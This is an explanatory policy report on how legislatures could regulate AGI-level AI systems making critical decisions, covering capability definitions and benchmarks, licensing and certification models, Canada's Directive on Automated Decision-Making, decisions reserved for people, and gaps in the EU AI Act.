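# Regulation Needed Before AGI-Level AI Systems Can Make Critical Decisions

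## What AGI-level systems and critical decisions are, and how critical work is authorised today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, as opposed to software for a single task such as reading X-rays. If such systems are to decide on medical treatment, prison sentences, loans or the running of a power grid, someone must have the legal power to authorise them. Legislatures have long controlled dangerous and consequential work, but they wrote almost all of the rules for human professionals, machines with one function, or companies that people run. Regulating AGI-level systems in critical decisions largely means working out which of those rules still hold when a general-purpose machine decides, and what a legislature would have to add.

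### AGI-level systems

An AGI-level system matches skilled people across most cognitive work. This wording is close to a scale that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, which rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. A system can rate highly on one measure and poorly on the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text) were general but not very good. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the scale as rating a general system "Competent" when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and "Expert" at the 90th. AGI-level corresponds roughly to "Competent".

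In that definition, "skilled" means that the system is compared with working radiologists or loan officers, not with the general public. Because of the word "most", a system can meet the definition by reaching the median on nearly everything, even if it falls far below the median on the one task a hospital wants it for.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead measures AI systems against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and measures them with adapted human tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%. That total is now out of date, but it shows how an average can hide a missing ability. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage,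 the ability to go on learning from recent experience. The tests also measure cognition and deliberately leave out specialised working knowledge, so even a score of 100% would not show that a system can set a drug dose. For legal purposes, the comparison with skilled workers is more useful than this one.

Whether AGI already exists depends largely on the definition. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg disagreed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting. Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard. *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by the AI testing organisation METR, quotes that standard as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

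The current figures support Legg, though the gap is closing fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the benchmark. Anthropic's product page for its newest general model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports 41.3% for that model and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Reliability is a separate weakness. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Independent errors would produce a drop of about that size, since a system that is right 97% of the time gets four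 answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

Models also do better where a computer can check the answer than where the work calls for judgment. In November 2026, METR published a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed ones useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Many critical decisions call for judgment, such as parole decisions, which can't be checked automatically on the day a board makes them.

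### Critical decisions

A critical decision is one where an error can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or livelihood, or failure of an essential service. This definition does not depend on difficulty, so it includes routine decisions such as renewing a prescription for a blood thinner and excludes hard tasks such as proving a theorem.

Software already has a share in such decisions. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, cite COMPAS, a program that judges across the United States have used for years to estimate risk when they sentence offenders, and similar tools in hiring and credit. How much of the decision the software takes makes a large difference to what the law should demand:

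- A system advises when it offers a recommendation and a person decides. A judge with a COMPAS score is in this position.
- A system decides subject to review when its output settles the case unless a person steps in, for example when software declines a loan and the applicant can ask an officer to reconsider.
- A system decides alone when no person looks at the individual case. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before the US Congress, would allow this for prescriptions, as Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, and Utah has gone ahead with a trial of AI prescription renewals.

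The categories are hard to separate in practice. A judge who follows every score has handed over the decision, even if the law gives judges discretion.

Keeping people in charge has drawbacks too. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting automated systems can mean going back to human decision-makers, who have their own biases, and giving up speed, savings and possibly accuracy. They also point out that errors are much harder to define for some critical decisions than for others. Everyone would call a tenfold overdose an error, but people disagree about what counts as one in sentencing or lending. Researchers have counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which no system can satisfy at the same time. A regulator who wants to permit AI in sentencing has to decide what counts as an error before any test can begin.

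### Who builds the system and who uses it

AI law has separate terms for the technology and the organisations behind it, and many of them come from European product legislation, including the EU AI Act. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and companies build it into many products. A system is the model together with everything around it, which in a hospital might include the instructions, the filters, the links to patient records and the screen a nurse looks at. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its name. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the system in its own work. The intended purpose is the use that the provider declares for its product, and most product safety law depends on it.

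An approval has to cover the whole system, including the rules that decide which model answers, and not just one model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has safeguards against misuse in biology, and in most of Anthropic's applications a question that triggers them goes automatically to a less capable model, Opus 5. A hospital that had tested only Fable 5.2 could therefore receive some of its answers from a model it had never tested.

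### Three ways of authorising critical work

Societies license people to do critical work. A doctor passes examinations, works under supervision for some years and then receives a licence from a medical board, which can revoke it. The examinations cover a tiny part of what the doctor will meet in practice, so the board infers that somebody who has passed them and treated patients under supervision will probably cope with similar cases and notice when a case is beyond them. The board also relies on fear, because a doctor who carelessly prescribes ten times the right dose may lose a career that took a decade to build.

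Product certification, by contrast, approves a specific design for a specific use. The manufacturer of an airliner's fuel pump specifies what the pump does, on which aircraft, and at what temperatures and pressures. The aviation authority checks the design against written requirements and approves it for that use, and a significant change to the design needs new approval. This process assumes that the pump's purpose and design stay fixed, so that this year's test results still apply to pumps made next year. American regulation of medical software takes the same approach. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under its rules for software as a medical device, most of them for narrow, well-defined tasks, as Bressman and colleagues report. These clearances suggest that product certification can work for AI, provided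 that each tool does only one thing.

Banking is an example of how an organisation is supervised. The supervisor licenses the bank, sets the capital it must hold against losses and monitors it, but does not approve each loan. Its examiners read files and ask staff why they lent to one customer and refused another. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supervisor can order changes, fine the bank or, as a last resort, close it. This system assumes that staff can explain their choices and that their explanations bear some relation to what they really did.

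Most critical work combines these methods. A surgical patient depends on a licensed surgeon, a certified ventilator and an inspected hospital, and each control covers gaps in the others.

### Why a general system fits none of them

Passing medical examinations is much weaker evidence of fitness to practise for a machine than for a person. This matters if a hospital wants a general-purpose model to diagnose patients and prescribe for them, where licensing seems natural because a doctor does the same work. Kelly and colleagues found that models which perform at a very high level in mathematics and science still sometimes fail to count the coffee mugs in a picture. A person who passed the medical examinations would not have such gaps, so nobody designed the examinations to find them.

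Bressman and colleagues nevertheless favour a licence for clinical AI. Bergman, a researcher who also supports the idea, described how it could work in an interview in *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. It would then work in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases, and receive a licence only for a defined scope and a limited time. The supervised period is the best part of the proposal because clinicians would observe how the system handles actual cases instead of inferring this from examination results. It does not change the fact that a model has no career, income or reputation to protect, so the threat of revocation can deter only the company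 behind it.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an American policy group, tries to fill that gap by treating sophisticated AI as a "provider", the American term for someone who gives medical care. It would require a bond and cover equivalent to malpractice insurance, so that patients had somebody to claim from. The incentive to take care would fall on a company, however, which brings the scheme close to supervising an organisation. Medical boards have also never faced a problem of this scale, because a bad doctor harms the patients of one practice, while a fault in a widely used model can appear on the same day in every hospital that runs it.

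Product certification depends on a defined intended purpose, which a general system lacks. Anthropic markets Fable 5.2 for software, finance, physics and hardware design, and no test programme could cover everything a customer might ask of it. Responsibility is also hard to assign. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* points out that one company may build the foundation model, another may adjust it and a third may add plug-ins, with no clear regulatory accountability. The design also changes between versions. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index and its successor scored 41.3%, a difference large enough that most test results for the older version would not describe the newer one. A provider could certify only a narrow product that runs on a general model, such as a tool that adjusts insulin doses. That would be reasonable as long as the tool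 stays within its task and the underlying model does not change, but it would not work for a system whose main appeal is that it can handle any request.

Supervision of organisations still works best when an AI system makes the decisions, because regulators can still inspect and fine the hospital or the bank. Explanations become less reliable. When an examiner asks why the system refused a loan, the bank can produce an explanation generated by the model, but it may not describe the process that led to the refusal. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer offer a partial view of that process. The view may be getting worse, as Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of DeepMind judged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less transparent, a worrying trend that 凤凰网 also reported. They work for a competitor of OpenAI, so their judgement calls for some caution, but they also thought that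 developers could keep the reasoning readable in more capable models if they designed for it.

A workable regime will probably have to combine supervised practice from medicine, declared limits and control of changes from aviation, and permanent inspection from banking.

### Statutes, standards, guidance and liability

Such a regime would consist of several kinds of rule. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce, and it tends to use broad terms. The May 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act, which Curl and Rozenshtein summarise, required companies that build high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but that phrase does not specify what an engineer should measure. Technical standards can set out test methods, thresholds and record-keeping in detail. Standards bodies produce them, and industry experts do much of the drafting.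 Following a standard is usually voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. In the European Union, those who follow harmonised standards gain a legal presumption of compliance. Guidance is a regulator's published account of how it interprets the law. A regulator can revise it in weeks, but it does not normally bind a court. New models appear every few months and statutes take years, so test scores written into a statute would soon be out of date. The statute should therefore set the duty and leave the numbers somewhere easier to change.

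The other basic choice is timing, which Curl and Rozenshtein put first among their seven factors in AI policy design. Pre-deployment approval is permission that an authority must give before anyone uses a system. Under liability, a person who has been harmed sues afterwards, and whoever is legally responsible pays. Approval can prevent the harm, but it delays useful systems and depends on the authority knowing what to test. Liability doesn't require that foresight and lets good systems start sooner, but the victim has to prove what caused the harm, the defendant has to have the money, and money cannot restore a life or five years spent in prison. Doctors are subject to both, because they need a licence to practise and can be sued for negligence. The argument for prior approval is strong for AI systems that make critical decisions, because many of their errors are irreversible. Liability would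 still have to cover the errors that the tests missed.

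## Deciding which decisions AI may take and which stay with people

Before an authority can approve a system, the legislature has to choose which decisions anyone may apply to automate. Sorting decisions one at a time works better than sorting them by sector, because a single sector contains very different decisions. A hospital, for example, decides when to reorder bandages and when to withdraw life support, and no single rule suits both. Sorting by sector is simpler, and the EU AI Act does something close to it with its list of high-risk uses.

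### Scoring a decision

The description of each decision has to be narrow. "Welfare" is too broad to score, while "refusing a claim for unemployment benefit because the claimant earned too much" is about right. The regulator can then ask five questions:

- How bad is the harm if the decision is wrong? It could be a small loss of money, a lost income, or a death.
- Can anyone undo it? A bank can unfreeze an account, but nobody can give back a year in prison.
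- How long do people have to catch the error before it does harm?
- How many people would one shared flaw hit? With a widely used model, it could be everybody whose case has the same feature.
- Does the decision need a person whom the public can hold to account, however accurate the machine is?

Severity, reversibility, time and reach can each get a score from 1 (little concern) to 3 (serious concern). The question about accountability is yes-or-no.

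The scores are more useful separately than added together, because each calls for a different safeguard and a sum lets several low scores offset a very high one. If the harm is severe and permanent, the system should normally only advise. If one flaw could affect many people, the authority should start with a small number of cases and monitor the overall results, since an official who reviews single files won't notice the same mistake in ten thousand others. If the answer to the accountability question is yes, the decision stays with people regardless of the other scores.

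Time is an awkward criterion because having less of it makes errors more dangerous and human review harder. A person can check a decision before it takes effect when there are weeks to spare, but not when there are only seconds, so for those fast decisions people have to set limits in advance on what the system can do.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada has run a scheme of this kind since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a federal department uses software to make, or help make, an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The department must first complete a questionnaire, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and publish the result. The questionnaire has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points in total, and the percentage scored determines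 which of four levels the system is assigned.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Usual effect of a decision | Little or none, brief | Moderate, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Who takes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A person must | A person must |
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
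| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for each refusal | Individual, for each refusal | Individual, for each refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers, so elected politicians have to approve a Level IV system. The most important boundary is between Levels II and III, because from Level III up, software may not make the final decision.

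These requirements come from the 2023 version. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. An earlier draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the boundary between Levels II and III. It also proposed that a senior official approve even the lowest-risk systems and that departments record every time staff overrode the software.

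The directive's best feature is its scope. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the software supplies only a score or a summary, so a department can't avoid the rules by having a clerk confirm each result. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for Employment Insurance covers a model that only ranks a backlog of recalculations so that officers can deal with the most important ones first. The directive still has large gaps. It excludes the tax agency, the armed forces, national security systems, and software that merely automates a calculation or applies a clear legal rule.

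The arithmetic is harder to defend. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, more than the 52 for the system's impact on people and the environment. A project that scored the maximum for impact and for the type of decision (another 8 points), but zero elsewhere, would have 60 points out of 169, or 36%. That is Level II, so the software could take very harmful and irreversible decisions on its own. No real project would score zero on everything else, but a department with tidy, non-sensitive data could get a low rating for a dangerous use.

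Two other rules lower scores. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a system looks safer when the department knows less about it. The second rule cuts a project's risk score by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A project with 95 points (56%, Level III) would drop to about 81 (48%, Level II) and would no longer need a person to take the final decision.

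The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that such ratings can create risks when people make mistakes or misread them. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for much stricter controls on advanced AI, comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. A legislature that copied the Canadian scheme could fix its worst fault by requiring Level IV for any decision that can cause grave and irreversible harm, whatever its total score.

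### Decisions that law and policy already reserve for people

For a few decisions, governments have required a human decision-maker without scoring the decision first. The use of nuclear weapons is the best-known example. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of that decision, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, as the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records. The agreement is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it gives neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

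Congress put a similar policy into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that AI may support early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft of the next defence act that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The ban was not yet law on 8 December 2026, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

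Even if AI were completely banned from making launch decisions, it would still have considerable influence over them. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Existing policy also permits AI in early warning, and a president with a few minutes to respond to a reported attack depends heavily on that warning. If a model produces a false alarm, a human still decides how to respond, but using information that nobody has had much time to check.

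Some American states have reserved more ordinary decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one as medically unnecessary. A broader Illinois law, passed in August 2025, bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, although therapists may use it for administrative work.

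The California approach has less of a downside for patients because it applies only to refusals, so software can still speed up approvals. The Illinois law covers the whole activity, so a person who can't find or afford a therapist may end up with no therapy. That could still be the right choice if AI therapy does more harm than going without, but this needs to be settled by evidence, and the answer may change as the systems do.

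### The argument for permanent reservation, and the reply

Some people would have humans make certain decisions even if machines made fewer mistakes. Their argument starts with legitimacy. A state that imprisons people or removes their children claims authority over them, and in a democracy that authority passes from voters, through legislation, to officials who can be questioned and removed. An AI model holds no office and has no career to lose if a court finds it acted unlawfully.

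Another argument for leaving some decisions to people is the dignity of the person being judged. An offender can address a human judge who knows what it is to be afraid or sorry, and who might be persuaded to show mercy. On this view, a sentence of the right length can still wrong an offender if no person has listened to them.

The arguments from legitimacy, accountability and dignity for leaving decisions with people are less decisive than they seem. A legislature could delegate a decision to a named system by statute, much as it does to unelected officials. A department can answer in court for its software as it does for its staff. And an exhausted official who spends three minutes on a claimant's file doesn't treat the claimant with much dignity either.

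The most serious objection to keeping decisions with people is that they may make more errors than an AI system would. If people get 2% of cases wrong and a system would get 1% wrong, keeping 100,000 decisions a year with people causes 1,000 extra errors. In medicine, some of those errors would cause deaths. In lending or bail, people would lose a home or spend months in jail for no good reason, and they could fairly ask why the legislature preferred the less accurate method.

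There is some evidence that leaving decisions to people can lead to much worse outcomes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared New York City judges' bail decisions with the predictions of a fairly simple algorithm. In simulations, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though the researchers had to estimate how defendants whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released.

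The reply depends, however, on people agreeing about what an error is and being able to count them. Bail decisions come fairly close to meeting both conditions, because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. Nobody can measure the error rate of nuclear launch decisions, and an average would be little comfort after one mistake. Sentencing has no agreed definition of an error.

Permanently reserving a decision for people makes most sense when the state is judging what a person deserves or choosing whose interests to sacrifice. It makes much less sense for a drug dose, where the patient mainly wants the right dose. If a legislature reserves a technical decision because the evidence for AI is still poor, it should set a date to review the restriction and publish an estimate of the harm the delay causes. Otherwise a temporary restriction could easily last for decades.

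A person can also decide with advice from AI, which may keep much of the gain in accuracy while leaving somebody responsible. This works only if the person weighs the advice. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) notes that how well human oversight works depends heavily on its design.

### Sorting three decisions

The table applies the five questions to three decisions. The scores are judgments that a regulator would have to defend in public, but they show how similarly serious decisions can need different treatment.

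| | Rerouting power on a grid | Refusing a welfare claim | Sentencing an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Irreversibility | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortage of time | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reach of one flaw | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountable person needed? | Only to choose who loses power | Yes, where the rules leave discretion | Yes |
| Result | AI acts within limits | AI may approve, a person refuses | A person decides |

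**Rerouting power.** When a transmission line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload and fail. In August 2003, a chain of failures that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, after a software fault silenced the alarms in a control room. Severity is therefore 3. Operators can reverse a switching command, but not the harm from a long blackout, so irreversibility is 2. Operators may have only minutes or seconds to act, and a software flaw could black out a whole region.

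The fastest power grid emergencies leave no time for a person to act on an AI system's advice, and grids already rely on automatic relays that disconnect equipment in a fraction of a second. Although the severity of a possible failure would otherwise be a reason to limit AI to advice, it is sensible to let the system reroute power by itself within fixed limits on voltage and line loading, enforced by separate protective equipment. Neighbouring regions should avoid adopting the same model at the same time.

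Sometimes no route can carry the load and the grid operator has to cut off some customers' power. Choosing between a hospital, a factory and a suburb is a decision about whose interests matter most, so accountable people should set the priorities beforehand. The system can then follow them in an emergency.

**Refusing a welfare claim.** A wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay rent. Back payments restore the money but not a lost home, so severity and irreversibility both score 2. There is usually time to check a refusal before it takes effect, especially if existing payments continue during the review.

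A single flaw in an automated system can harm many people. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, estimated people's fortnightly earnings by spreading their annual income evenly across the year. The estimate could be badly wrong for anyone with irregular work, and the government raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people before it abandoned the method. Robodebt did not need AI, and a department might even have described it as automating a calculation, which Canada's directive does not cover.

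An AI system can approve straightforward benefit claims by itself, which also shortens the queue for everyone else, but an officer should decide any refusal. A mistaken approval costs the treasury some money, while a mistaken refusal hurts a claimant who may have no savings. Officers who see one file at a time would probably have missed the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme, so the department also needs to watch for sudden changes in refusal rates and successful appeals. Claimants may have separate legal rights to contest an automated decision.

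A wrong criminal sentence can take years of someone's life that can't be given back. An appeal can correct the error, but a short sentence may be over before a court hears the appeal. If every judge in a state used the same model, any bias in it would affect every courtroom. Someone must also be accountable for the sentence, because it is the state's judgment of what a person deserves.

Judges can use software and still decide sentences themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from the program COMPAS, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. AI could also find similar cases or calculate the range that sentencing guidelines permit.

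Reserving sentencing for judges can still lead to unfairness, since two judges may give very different sentences for much the same crime. To reduce this, the judge could write down a provisional sentence before seeing any output from the AI system. The system would then report how far that sentence departs from those in similar cases, and the judge would have to change it or explain the difference in open court. Past sentences have their own biases, so matching them would not prove that a sentence was fair.

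## Checking general AI laws for gaps

Once a legislature has chosen which decisions to open to AI, it has to find out how far existing law controls them. It can do this by picking one decision, such as refusing a benefit claim, and following a system from development to use. At each step, the legislature can note who has a duty, when that duty starts, and whether anybody must give permission first. Permission is almost never required. General AI laws mostly require companies to test, document and disclose, and they leave the company or the user to decide whether the system is good enough.

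### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

The Act's rules for AI systems ban nine practices, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists. They include social scoring and some predictions that a person will commit a crime. The next tier is high-risk systems, and a system can fall into it under either Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment.

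The models track applies regardless of how a model is used. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples: chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools.

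Only the models track is fully working. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by Annex I, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

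Systems put on the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives a company that wants to avoid the rules a good reason to sell early.

### From release to a benefits office

Suppose a laboratory releases a general model in the EU, and a benefits office wants to use it to decide claims. Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The table shows the duties once the high-risk rules apply.

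| Step | Who has the duty | Main duties | Must anyone approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Laboratory | Few, because the Act excludes research before release; it must notify the Commission of a most advanced model | No |
| Releasing the model | Laboratory, as model provider | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; systemic risk work for the most advanced models | No |
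| Building a claims tool on the model | Software company, as provider | Risk management, testing, data quality, technical file, conformity assessment, registration | No |
| Using the claims tool | Benefits office, as deployer | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee it, monitor it, assess its effect on rights | No |
| Using a general chatbot for claims instead | Benefits office, now as provider | Everything the software company would have had to do | No |

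When the laboratory releases the model, it has no duty to find out how often the model misjudges benefit claims. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and a fault that led to thousands of wrongful refusals might cause such harm. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models also misread payslips.

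The software company has far heavier duties. It must test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so one company could set its limit for wrongful refusals at 1%, a competitor could set it at 4%, and both could declare that they comply.

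The last row of the table is the most awkward. According to the European Commission's page *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An office that sets up a general chatbot to decide claims has done the third, so it has to produce a technical file and a risk assessment for a system it didn't build and can't inspect.

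The Digital Omnibus lists what the original provider must provide, including known limitations, failure modes and targeted access for testing. However, a provider can escape this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do simply by adding a sentence to its terms. The benefits office could still obtain the general documentation that every model provider must supply to companies building on its model, but that documentation won't show how the chatbot handles irregular earnings.

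This arrangement is partly defensible. A laboratory can't foresee every use of its model, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible for an office that ignored a plain warning. The rule would also work well if it deterred offices from improvising. But an office under pressure to clear a backlog may go ahead anyway, and then the organisation that knows least about the system has all the legal duties.

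### The same model in a hospital

In a hospital, the rules depend on the use the maker declares. If a company sells a diagnostic tool that runs on the general model, the tool is a medical device. Device law already requires most diagnostic software to have a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to check products. The AI Act's duties for the tool start in August 2028. If a company sells a system for sorting patients in an emergency department, Annex III of the Act covers it, and the duties start in December 2027.

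A doctor might instead paste a patient's notes into a general chatbot and ask for a dose. If the chatbot's provider has excluded medical use, the chatbot is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. The hospital could become a provider if it officially adopted the chatbot for this use. But the Act defines intended purpose by what a provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and a doctor using the chatbot informally writes none of these. It is unclear how much informal use would change the intended purpose, and the hospital may not know about that use.

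A legislature could close this gap by attaching the duty to the decision instead of the product. A hospital could then let an AI system set a dose only if the system was authorised for dosing, however it was labelled. This would give hospitals a reason to find out which AI systems their doctors were using. Enforcement would be harder than checking products at the point of sale, because inspectors would have to check how thousands of hospitals use AI.

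### Where the high-risk rules stop short

The dependence on intended purpose grew slightly in 2026. The preamble of the Digital Omnibus describes a safety function as a purpose that the provider determines, so a maker who describes its software as a convenience feature seems to avoid having it classified as a safety component. But under the amended Article 6, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, even if its maker sells it for convenience or efficiency. A court would probably give the article more weight than the preamble, but a company may rely on the preamble until one does.

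Article 6(3) offers another way out for the uses in Annex III. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the decision, and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
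- It does a preparatory task for an assessment.

The preparatory-task condition is the most open to abuse. A model might condense a claimant's 60-page file to one page for an officer. If the summary omits the letter that explains a missed appointment, the officer will refuse the claim in good faith. The provider might argue that the tool only performs a preparatory task, whereas Canada's directive would cover it.

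The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal circumstances or behaviour, and many benefits tools do that. A provider that considers its system exempt must record why and register the system. According to *EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the exemption narrowly and assess connected systems as a whole, so a company can't escape the rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking modules. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even so, the provider makes the initial judgment, and an authority sees the reasoning only if it asks.

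Self-assessment is a larger gap because it affects systems that everyone agrees are high-risk. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers in all eight Annex III areas except biometrics use "internal control", a procedure without a notified body. The maker of a tool that helps judges interpret the facts of a case would check its own product and declare that it complies. Self-declaration works tolerably for toys and simple machines, where detailed standards exist and a buyer can often see a fault. Almost all of the European standards for high-risk AI are unfinished, and a defendant can't see a fault in software that a judge consulted.

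The Act does require prior permission for a few uses of AI. Police must get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority before using live facial recognition in public, for a limited time and place, with a 24-hour exception for emergencies. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the system's output alone. European legislators were therefore willing to require prior permission when they thought the threat to liberty serious enough, but they didn't extend the requirement to software that influences whether someone goes to prison.

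Some critical uses lie outside the Act. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, a model that serves both an army and a hospital is still covered in the hospital. Only a small part of the Act applies to certain products with their own safety regimes, such as aircraft and cars. The Digital Omnibus added machinery to that group, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

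The Commission can add new uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. The criteria it must consider are similar to the five questions for sorting decisions, and under the Act, harm to health or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The criteria are good, but they only determine which systems must follow the high-risk procedures, not whether a particular system may be used.

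### The 2026 incidents and the research exclusion

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most advanced AI models and access to them, require providers to reduce risks, restrict or recall models, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, still prefers technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases that those discussions don't resolve. It is also small for the job. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

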